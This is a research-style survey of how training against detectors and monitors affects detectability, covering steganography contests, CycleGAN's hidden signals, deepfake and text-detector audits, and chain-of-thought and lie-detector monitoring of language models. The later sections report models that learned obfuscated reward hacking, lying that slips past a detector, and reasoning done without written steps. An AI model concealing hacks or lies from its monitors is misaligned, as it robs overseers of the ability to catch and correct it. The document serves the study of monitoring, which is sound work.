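The simulation starts with J-Uniward, a standard scheme for JPEG images, and a neural network trained to detect it. In each round, Alice creates a new stego version of every image, designed to evade the newest detector. She uses the network's gradient to find whether raising a frequency value would make the image look more or less suspicious. She then doubles the penalty for changes in the suspicious direction and halves it for changes in the other. She adjusts the penalties for as few values as she can, since adjusting them all would probably leave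 an obvious trace of its own.

She then compares all the versions of an image $z_0,\dots,z_k$ that she has made so far, and keeps the one whose worst score across the pool of past detectors $F$ is lowest:

$$y=\arg\min_{z\in\{z_0,\dots,z_k\}}\;\max_{f\in F}\;f(z)$$

Finally, Alice trains a new detector on the chosen images and adds it to the pool. She keeps the old detectors because otherwise she might return to a trick that an earlier one could catch. Bernard and colleagues proved that the highest score any detector in the pool gives a particular image converges as the pool grows, because adding a detector can never lower the maximum and the scores have an upper limit. The proof doesn't show that the scores converge to a level where Eve fails.

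They reported that the error of a detector called XuNet rose from 7.1% to 20.7% after eight rounds, with JPEG quality at 75 and 0.4 hidden bits per non-zero frequency value. In the same setting, its error was only 11.8% against a rival scheme that used a GAN to learn the costs. With JPEG quality at 95, its error rose from 23.4% to 49.2% after three rounds, almost the same as guessing.

These results are the strongest evidence against the lesson from HUGO. Unlike the RealGen experiment, the contest trained a new detector in every round, and the new detector still did worse than the detector for the original scheme. The optimisation therefore removed evidence that XuNet could use, rather than just moving it elsewhere.

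The qualification "that XuNet could use" matters. In a later paper, *Backpack* (2022), the same researchers, Bernard, Bas and colleagues, found that each new version of Alice's images evaded the latest detector but was usually still detected by the earlier ones. Their new method, also called Backpack, adjusts the costs by gradient descent until an image evades the whole pool of detectors. Each value in the file changes by −1, 0 or 1, and a gradient can't pass through a choice between whole numbers, so Backpack uses a smooth approximation of the choice and gradually makes it sharper.

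The table shows the error rates, in percent, of four detectors at JPEG quality 75. Only XuNet was part of the simulated contest. SRNet is also a neural network, and DCTR and GFR use features designed by people.

| Scheme | XuNet | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-Uniward | 7.5 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 10.0 |
| The 2020 method | 22.0 | 10.7 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| Backpack | 47.6 | 15.6 | 32.9 | 31.5 |

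Every detector did worse, including the three that Alice had not considered, which differs from the results for HUGO and MOD. But the benefit was very uneven. Backpack moved XuNet's error rate 94% of the way from its original value to chance, and SRNet's only 22%.

XuNet's error for Backpack implies only that the total variation distance between covers and stego images is at least 0.05, while SRNet's implies at least 0.69. If Alice had tested her images only with newly trained copies of XuNet, she would have thought them almost undetectable, even though SRNet, also a published network, could identify most of them.

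Bernard and colleagues then added SRNet and a third network, EfficientNet, to the contest. At the payload they had optimised for, the resulting images were harder for all three networks to detect than J-Uniward's. By the third round, the computation took about 16 minutes per image. When the researchers reused the same costs to hide a quarter or half as much data, the images became easier to detect than J-Uniward's, even though hiding less normally makes detection harder. Costs optimised for photographs from one source also left images from another source highly detectable. Bernard and colleagues attribute that failure to the detectors, which also work poorly on unfamiliar sources.

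A different experiment, on uncompressed images, showed the overshooting that theory predicts for a generator trained against a fixed detector. The error of a newly trained XuNet rose from 15% to 20% in the first two rounds, then fell and began to fluctuate. Alice's images had passed every detector in the pool, but the next detector could learn to spot the changes that let them pass. The proof implies that the fluctuations should eventually die out, but they hadn't after eight rounds.

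Some traces are hard to remove whatever Alice optimises. JPEG files saved at quality 100 have very regular rounding errors when a program decompresses them, and hidden data disturbs this pattern. A version of XuNet that uses these rounding errors was wrong only 0.03% of the time at 0.1 hidden bits per non-zero frequency value. Bernard and colleagues therefore cut the payload to 0.01 bits before starting the contest. XuNet's error rate then rose from 5.97% to 36.44% in four rounds, so Alice got close to safety, but mostly because she hid very little data.

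### Networks that learn to hide information

Alice can also leave the design of the scheme to a neural network. In 2017, Jamie Hayes and George Danezis trained three networks together in *Generating Steganographic Images via Adversarial Training*. One network receives an image and a message and produces a stego image. Another recovers the message, and a third tries to distinguish stego images from covers. The loss for the first network combines three penalties:

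$$L=\lambda_A\,d(\text{cover},\text{stego})+\lambda_B\,d(\text{message},\text{recovered})-\lambda_E\,L_{\text{Eve}}$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two items, $L_{\text{Eve}}$ is the detecting network's loss, and the $\lambda$ values weight the terms. The first network does well when the image barely changes, the message can be recovered and the detecting network fails.

Hayes and Danezis found that the resulting scheme could compete with the best human-designed schemes of the time. But like an ordinary GAN, the method can leave traces that its own detecting network misses. Bernard and colleagues' result with SRNet suggests that a different network could well find them.

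A hidden message can also appear when nobody wants one. Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler found an example in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). CycleGAN is an image translator, and they trained it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. Discriminators compared its maps and photographs with real ones. A further loss penalised any difference between the original photograph $x$ and the one rebuilt from its map:

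$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert_1$$

Here $F$ turns a photograph into a map and $G$ turns a map into a photograph.

A street map doesn't show what is on a roof, so many different photographs should lead to the same map. But the rebuilt photographs contained small details of the originals, such as objects on rooftops, that weren't visible in the maps. Chu and colleagues found that $F$ had stored these details in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern, which $G$ had learned to decode. They confirmed this by adding a barely visible pattern to a map they chose, which made $G$ produce an unrelated photograph they had picked in advance.

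The training objective explains much of this behaviour. The reconstruction loss rewards any way of carrying extra information through the map, and the discriminator penalises only the methods it can detect. Schwarz and colleagues later found that discriminators have trouble with weak high-frequency signals, the kind CycleGAN used to carry the information. Training a language model to reach correct answers while a monitor penalises some of its written reasoning could create a similar incentive.

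CycleGAN's channel is far from perfect secrecy, though. The loss doesn't require its maps to follow the exact distribution of real maps, and there is no secret key. Chu and colleagues made the pattern visible by increasing the local contrast of a map. A detector trained to separate CycleGAN's maps from real ones would probably find the pattern easily, but training against CycleGAN's own discriminator had not removed it.

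## How detectors fare on deployed systems

Companies usually change the training objective, architecture, data and size together when they release a new generator, and often publish little about any of them. Tests on deployed systems therefore can't isolate the effect of the objective, but they show how well detectors work in practice and whether the results are consistent with those of the controlled experiments.

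### Deepfakes that people reported in 2024

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or of TrueMedia.org, a free deepfake-checking site, had flagged as possible AI fakes in 2024. Many of these items turned out to be real. The researchers tested three open detectors for each medium as published, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial detectors. The table shows AUROC, with the first two columns of figures averaged over the three open detectors.

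| Medium | Older test sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their results for individual detectors support the audio and image figures but imply a drop of about 41% for video.

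After retraining, the best open video and audio detectors performed about as well as the best commercial ones, so Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data. The image detectors improved less, perhaps because they were retrained on only about 1,200 images.

These figures depend partly on which items people submitted and how the researchers labelled them. The researchers left out anything they couldn't confidently call real or fake, which probably removed some of the most convincing fakes. When no outside source could settle whether an audio clip was fake, they labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. This rule favours commercial audio detectors. However, people tended to submit items they couldn't judge by eye, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been.

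Two of the frozen video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, and retraining narrowed the gap to 5.4%. This resembles the bedroom comparison, in which detectors trained on GANs missed most diffusion images until they were retrained. But the researchers identified the diffusion videos partly by their visible watermarks, which the retrained video detectors could also have learned to recognise.

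### Image generators from 2025 and 2026

Frozen detectors do even worse on recent image generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them on images from 26 generators, 12 of which date from 2026. They saved every image as a JPEG and removed the metadata so the detectors couldn't rely on file format. Most detectors scored close to 50% accuracy, and three caught at most 0.2% of the fakes.

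Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of the images. The design Wang and colleagues used for ProGAN in 2019 rose from 52.8% to 84.8% accuracy, ahead of 13 of the 16 other designs. The best detector, Ding and colleagues' own, reached 88.5%. The frozen detectors had evidently failed more because of their training data than their architecture.

Compression may explain some of the original failures. The detector SAFE caught 0.2% of the recompressed images here, but it had also missed nearly all fakes after repeated sharing in Li and colleagues' experiment. SAFE's result alone is therefore weak evidence that newer generators leave fewer artifacts.

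An accuracy of 88.5% is also well below the near-perfect results that Ricker and colleagues got by retraining on a single generator. Ding and colleagues' training set had only about 240 fakes per generator, and their detector still flagged about 10% of real images as fake. Its accuracy on two other collections of recent images was 69.8% and 68.3%. Gushchin and colleagues had 1.1 million training images, and their best retrained detector had an AUROC of 0.985 on unprocessed test images, so more data seems to recover much of the performance that the smaller experiment lacked.

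The 42 generators in Gushchin and colleagues' study include one pair that comes close to testing the effect of the training objective. Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an adversarial loss to produce a few-step version, Large-Turbo. The retrained detectors found the Turbo version easier to identify. This would be expected if adversarial training leaves more artifacts, but the smaller number of steps could also be responsible. Z-Image-Turbo, another few-step model, was among the hardest to detect. Gushchin and colleagues also excluded two older GANs because detectors identified their outputs almost perfectly in early trials. This fits the laboratory results too, although both GANs followed prompts poorly, so detectors may have recognized their outputs by their content.

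The decoder had less influence on detectability than Pandey's results might suggest. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev, but their images were harder to detect. Unlike Pandey's method, a detector trained on whole images can use traces from the rest of the generator, which apparently differ between these models.

### Are newer releases harder to detect?

The best evidence of a trend comes from X, where volunteers attach "Community Notes" to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) gathered 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they classed as AI-generated, largely from these notes, and an equal number of real photographs with misleading captions. They tested six detectors without retraining them. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the detection rate fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE and from 70.7% to 41.7%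 for B-Free. False alarm rates stayed roughly stable, so the detectors weren't just flagging fewer images of every kind. By the end, RINE flagged 39% of the generated images and about 31% of the real ones, so its result for a single image was almost no help in judging whether that image was generated.

These images from X include only those that somebody had noticed or suspected were generated, so detectors might well do worse on fakes that nobody questioned. Gemma 3, an open Google model, had the highest overall detection rate, 70.2%, but Chrysidis and colleagues had used it to help label the images, which may have inflated its score.

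Results for individual generators are less orderly. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the published version of B-Free is 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 99.0% on the later SDXL and 78.2% on Stable Diffusion 3. It is 60.2% accurate on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 72.1% on its successor, GPT-Image-2. Another detector, PatchCraft, is less accurate on GPT-Image-2 (63.5%) than on GPT-Image-1.5 (71.8%). B-Free's developers trained it with an early version of Stable Diffusion, so a generator's similarity to that model may matter more than its release date.

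The task changes more for video detectors. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) took nine detectors trained on videos with manipulated faces and tested them, without retraining, on clips from generators that create the whole scene. Seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 made the 2,420 clips, from prompts based on 271 real videos of people speaking. The detectors scored AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.70 on these clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an older type of face deepfake.

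Two detectors that Shykula and colleagues examined more closely did much worse on the four closed commercial generators than on the three open ones. The AUROC of one fell from 0.57 to 0.35, so it tended to rate the commercial clips as more authentic than real videos. The comparison isn't quite even, because the open generators also made clips from a real first frame and covered an extra type of scene. Human viewers identified 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 24.0% of the real videos, which is better than the paper's phrase "near chance" implies.

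### Audits of commercial text detectors

Commercial text detectors do far better on ordinary AI writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them and an open RoBERTa detector on reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés. The generated versions came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had false-alarm and miss rates of almost zero on medium and long passages and generally below 1% on short ones, except that it missed 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's short restaurant reviews.

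GPTZero and Originality.ai kept false alarms to 1% or less on longer texts. Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas teaches, reports that all three commercial tools lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words, as the theory of detection length predicts. Open detectors were much worse, with a false-alarm rate of up to 78% according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the same study.

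Epoch AI, a research group, later tested the same three commercial tools on 495 passages by 99 human authors, on AI text generated from prompts of a few words, and on AI text imitating a particular author. The Decoder reports that no tool missed more than 0.7% of the AI text from short prompts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%.

Zero false alarms in 495 passages is good evidence that the true false-alarm rate for such writing is below about 0.6%, if the passages are independent. Each author contributed five passages, so they aren't fully independent and the upper limit is somewhat higher. All the human texts date from before November 2022, which rules out hidden AI use, but some may have been in the detectors' training data.

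Other tests of the same products rank them differently. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran human-written texts through several detectors. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Originality.ai and Pangram flagged none of them, while some other tools flagged every text. The Guild argued that detectors can't tell a skilled writer from a machine that has learned to imitate one. The results for Originality.ai and Pangram count against that as a general rule, though the test didn't measure how much AI text those two would miss.

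The results of these audits match those of the controlled comparisons on plain assistant text, which Pangram also caught almost every time in Anand and colleagues' experiment. The audits can't show whether post-training is why this text gets caught, because every product they test is post-trained.

The results on imitation are less consistent. Epoch AI found that detection rates fell sharply when models received samples of an author's writing to copy. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, examples in the prompt did little to prevent detection, and only fine-tuning prevented it. The studies could disagree because they used different models, authors or detector versions. If Epoch's result holds up, a user can remove much of an assistant's recognisable style without training the model.

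These results don't show whether newer text models are easier or harder to detect. Pangram also did well on an earlier reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-Pro. In a study that included o1-Pro articles, it identified 99.3% of AI articles and outperformed each of five human experts (eSchool News, 2025). But Pangram's developers keep updating their detector. If its miss rate stays at 1% over several model releases, the text may have stayed equally easy to detect, or it may have become harder to detect while the detector improved. Only a detector kept fixed across releases could distinguish these explanations, but its training data would slowly go out of date, as happened on X.

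### Generator teams against detector teams

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between six teams that built text generators and 11 that built detectors. For each topic, a generator had to summarise about 25 news articles in at most 250 words. The detector teams received these summaries mixed with human-written ones, but not the source articles.

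The first of three rounds of detector tests used 104 summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people. AUROCs ranged from about 0.4 to 1. Over all 50 entries, the difference in detection between GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 was not statistically significant. The 12 entries that Iyer and colleagues list as strongest against GPT-3.5 all did slightly better against GPT-4, but nine of them came from one team, and GPT-3.5 could handle only six of the ten topics.

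The later rounds added summaries from the competing generators, and the results depended heavily on which detector was paired with which generator. In the third round, one generator entry produced an AUROC of 0.22 against one detector and 0.997 against another. Its text therefore contained clear evidence of its origin, but the first detector usually rated it as more human than the human-written summaries. In the most extreme case, the AUROC was 0.008, so the detector made this error almost every time, and reversing its scores would have made it almost perfect.

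That looks like the overshoot that can occur when a generator trains against a fixed detector. But the results list the teams only by code and omit how each generator was built, so a clever prompt or a badly designed detector could have had the same effect.

AUROCs rose from round to round. Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors improved, but some of the rise may have other causes. Of the 11 outside detector teams, only eight entered the second round and six the third, so weaker teams may have dropped out. The third test also reused 270 generated summaries from the second.

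In NIST's 2026 *GenAI* text challenge, generator teams submit models that other teams prompt to write both accurate and deliberately misleading narratives. Detector teams must also estimate what share of the public would believe each text. NIST scheduled a dry run for September and October 2026 but did not set dates for the scored phases.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Another approach uses no detector and looks for changes in a whole body of writing. In 2025, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues counted words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They projected how often each word would appear in 2024 based on the years before ChatGPT, then looked for words that appeared much more often than projected. Most were style words, such as "delves", rather than words tied to a medical subject.

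The gap between the projected and actual frequency also gives a minimum for how many abstracts a language model helped to write. Suppose a share $q$ of abstracts would contain a word from some list if nobody used a model, and a share $p$ actually do. If models processed a share $s$ of all abstracts, and a share $p_L$ of those contain such a word, then

$$p-q=s\,(p_L-q)\le s$$

because $p_L-q$ can't exceed 1. With lists of excess words, Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 13.5 percentage points, so models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. In some groups of papers the minimum reached 40%.

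The same words would be poor evidence that a particular author used a model. Suppose a listed word appears in 20% of unaided abstracts and in every abstract that a model processed. A gap of 13.5 points would then mean that models processed about 17% of abstracts, and that about 33.5% of all abstracts contain a listed word. Only about half of those would involve a model, so about half of the accusations based on a listed word would be false.

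The minimum also assumes that people's own word use followed the projection. If researchers picked up "delves" from reading AI text, some of the excess comes from their own writing. Writers can also learn to avoid a word. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found in 2025 that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", another word that ChatGPT often uses, kept becoming more common. Authors may have edited out "delve" and left other words typical of ChatGPT, or newer models may use "delve" less.

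If preference training exaggerates raters' tastes, one would expect excess vocabulary. But the word counts can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the example answers used in instruction tuning or the prompts that authors chose.

### Watermarks that companies add on purpose

Some traces in the outputs of deployed systems have nothing to do with how well training matched real data. Google embeds its SynthID watermark in the pixels of images from its generators, so removing the metadata, as Ding and colleagues did, does not remove the watermark. Their 26 generators include three from Google, and a detector trained on those images could have learned the watermark along with any other artifacts. Google could turn the watermark off without retraining its generators, and their images might then be harder to detect.

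The watermark is less of a concern in Gushchin and colleagues' test, where Google's Imagen 4 Ultra was relatively easy to detect. The training data for their retrained detectors came only from open generators, so the detectors could not have learned Google's watermark, although it might happen to resemble an artifact they had learned.

Text watermarks are less likely to affect the commercial audits. Pangram's *AI Education* states that Gemini's text carries SynthID too, but this watermark slightly biases choices between plausible words, and only someone with Google's key can readily check for it. Pangram missed short reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash more often than those by any other model, so if those reviews were watermarked, the watermark did little to help. NIST scheduled a separate challenge on embedding and detecting image watermarks for October 2026. Testing a generator with its watermark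 on and off would show how much of its detectability comes from the watermark.

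## Language models trained under a monitor of their reasoning or honesty

Training can give a language model the same kind of incentive that led CycleGAN to hide details in its maps. Developers use monitors to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's reasoning, internal state or actions, and a monitor's output can become part of the training reward, on purpose or by accident. A monitor works much like a detector of fake images, comparing a score with a threshold, but its developers have far less data to train and test it on.

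### No collection of verified honest answers

Anyone who wants to detect fake photographs can collect millions of real ones. The equivalent for honesty would be a large set of answers known to be honest and another set, from the same model, known to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody has such sets for strategic deception, meaning attempts to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

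Labelling an answer as strategic deception requires claims about what the model believes and what it is trying to do. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only have learned to respond to the name automatically. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following the story. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that an apparent lie is a mistake.

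Smith and colleagues put a GAN's generator at the lowest level of deception, together with the stick insect. The generator always misleads because training shaped it that way, without deciding to. Image and text detectors look for traces left by training, which can appear in every output. But a strategic lie may appear in one answer out of thousands, written in the same style as the honest ones.

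*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives an example in which a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The assistant's context includes a log entry about age-inappropriate content that the app recommended to children. In the deceptive reply, the assistant denies any unusual incidents. An honest assistant with a clean log could have written the same words, so a detector that sees only the reply cannot tell the two cases apart. Anyone who also has the log can.

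Monitors therefore need other evidence, such as the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Monitors can also use the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate, for instance, whether an answer is deceptive. Cundy and Gleave cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. But according to Smith and colleagues, the study behind those figures used fictional scenarios, so the probes may have partly detected role-play. OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

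Actions and their consequences leave evidence too, such as failed tests and log entries. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) reports that recent incidents, including some in which AI systems hacked other companies, left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. Those records help only if the model can't tamper with them, so Rein wants developers to protect them as they would any critical security system.

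### Rewards for the result alone

In the mildest case, training rewards only correct answers. No monitor's verdict affects the reward, and the model's reasoning changes only in ways that help it solve the task or at least don't interfere. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes readable, informative reasoning as a possible by-product of this training. But the reward does nothing to preserve those qualities. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

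A small addition to the reward can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning. Another language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, after 200 training steps. The training had not penalised any particular content, but the model left out steps that a monitor might have needed.

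### Penalties on what the model writes

Training can also penalise how an output looks. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model summarised loan applications and a second copy of the model decided on each loan using only the summary. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, and the second copy used the tone to decide. As with CycleGAN's maps, the penalty removed the visible form of the information, but the output still carried it. Smith and colleagues suspect this was more a reflex than a plan, but say further tests would be needed to tell.

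Penalties on outputs can also affect the reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually rewards or penalises an entire attempt, including the chain of thought. Suppose a monitor penalises 40% of the outputs that follow frank reasoning and 20% of those that follow vague reasoning. Frank reasoning then receives less reward on average, so it becomes rarer even though nobody graded it. The strength of this effect depends on how closely the reasoning and the output are linked.

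In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a penalty on a model's reasoning. As Cundy and Gleave describe it, a monitor read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning and penalised plans for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task. The model continued to reward hack, but its reasoning stopped showing signs of it and no longer triggered the monitor. Baker and colleagues called this "obfuscated reward hacking".

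Anwar and colleagues produced a similar model on a small scale. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to write short programs that passed visible tests, while a monitor checked its reasoning. Hidden tests then showed which programs worked, so here the researchers did have reliable labels. They selected a version of the model that often failed the hidden tests but concealed this in its reasoning. A frozen monitor that saw only the reasoning flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other solutions, so its flags did not help identify hacks. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, the result is evidence that such training can make a monitor ineffective, but not of how often that happens.

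*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning and wasn't part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

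If hacks became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most hacks still appeared in the reasoning, so a monitor would have kept much of its value. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change, rather than more training alone.

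Accidental pressure may do less damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well they could be monitored. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agreed, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The pressure in Google's run and in OpenAI's accident could have differed in strength or duration, which would fit what happens to generators trained against a detector.

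### Training the evidence back in

If the training objective can remove evidence from the reasoning, another objective might restore it. Anwar and colleagues tried this by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable. For one prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after chain of thought $k$, and let $L_i$ be the length of that output. The reward for attempt $i$ compares the output's probability after its own chain of thought with the average over all of them:

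$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

If the model would write the same hacked program with 90% probability after any of its chains of thought, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict the choice. The reward is high if the program is likely only after the reasoning that describes it.

They applied this reward to the model that had learned to conceal its hacks. The same frozen monitor then flagged 54.5% of the hacks, but also 20.1% of the other solutions. The full method adds a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. With this penalty, the monitor flagged 37.4% of hacks and 3.9% of other solutions. Rewarding only longer reasoning raised the share of hacks flagged to just 3.9%.

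Some of the gain may have come from changes in the model's behaviour rather than from more honest reasoning about the same behaviour. Its share of programs that truly worked became the highest of all the versions compared, and the remaining hacks may have been easier to notice. Nearly two thirds of those hacks still went undetected.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) identifies a limit to this approach. Suppose a monitor wants to know whether a program is a hack. For a given prompt, the information that the reasoning gives about the program has two parts:

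$$I_{\text{total}}=I_{\text{hack}}+I_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $I_{\text{hack}}$ is the information the reasoning gives about whether the program is a hack, and $I_{\text{rest}}$ is the information it gives about the program beyond that. Training raises their sum, but detecting hacks depends on $I_{\text{hack}}$. A model could raise the sum by writing more about variable names and formatting while revealing no more about the hack. In the paper, monitors generally became more accurate as the sum rose, so this may not be a serious problem in practice.

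This training never uses a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. Anwar and colleagues report that it also helped activation probes predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded beforehand.

### When a lie detector made models honest

Cundy and Gleave tested the most direct approach, using a lie detector's output to decide which answers to favour in training. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 questions with background information, each paired with a truthful and a deceptive reply. A reply counts as deceptive if the background information directly contradicts it. This definition avoids the labelling problem but covers only simple lies.

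The researchers trained a linear classifier on 5% of the examples, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and then used it to help label the rest. The simulated raters gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the preference formula used to train reward models, an undetected lie beats the truth in 73% of comparisons and a detected lie does so in 12%, though the paper gives the second figure as 5%.

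If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the raters favour the lie in a share $0.73(1-t)+0.12t$ of comparisons. This is below one half when $t$ exceeds about 38%. A model that learned only whether the raters favour lies on average should therefore be honest with any detector that catches more than this share.

The researchers compared two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from a reward model's score for each. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of replies without generating its own. The table shows three of the resulting models, with the middle column calculated from the formula above.

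| Method | Lies caught by the detector | Comparisons favouring the lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The GRPO model in the top row lied in nearly every answer, although the raters would usually have preferred the truth. It must have learned which lies the detector missed. GRPO models became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, and their lying rose gradually as the detector got worse. They seem to have followed the average preference, because they couldn't experiment with wording. A language model judged which answers were lies and agreed with people 91% of the time, so its mistakes may account for part of the low rates in the table.

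The detector caught about 68% of lies when its threshold was set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and about 91% when it was set for 1%. Accepting a few more false alarms could therefore leave a developer with an honest model instead of a deceptive one.

The strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model also mattered. With the detector at around 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty preserved the original model's honesty, much as it tends to preserve a text generator's artifacts, so it helps only if the original model is honest. With the weakest penalty, every reply followed the same template, which a person would notice after reading a few.

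With the more sensitive detector, the models stayed mostly honest even when the penalty was weak. Cundy and Gleave think this was because the reward model hadn't learned to recognise the few lies that got through. When they used a stronger reward model with access to the true scores, models generally lied more at the same detection rate. Some of the honesty therefore depended on a weakness in the reward model that a more capable one might not have.

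Almost all replies from the model that lied in 93% of its answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

That detector ran each reply through the original model and used the activations there, not those of the model being trained. The trained model could fool it only by changing its wording, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn to hide a lie from a probe of its own activations, or whether such a probe would still have caught these lies.

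### Reasoning that no longer needs writing down

Monitors can also lose evidence because models become more capable. When a model no longer needs to work through a problem in writing, it can solve the problem without leaving a record of how it did so, regardless of what its training rewarded.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their pretrained base model has lower perplexity, a measure of average next-token loss. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with better reasoning without a chain of thought. Larger training budgets lower perplexity and improve most other abilities, so the correlation alone doesn't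 establish that one causes the other.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. In simulated security tests, a monitor that saw only the models' actions missed more misbehaviour by recent models than by earlier ones.

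Likelihood training lowers perplexity, so better pretraining may make a base model's text harder to distinguish from human writing and also let later versions do more reasoning unseen. In both cases the objective stays the same, but the model gets better at meeting it. A description of the objective doesn't include how well a model meets it, so the objective alone may not predict what evidence remains.

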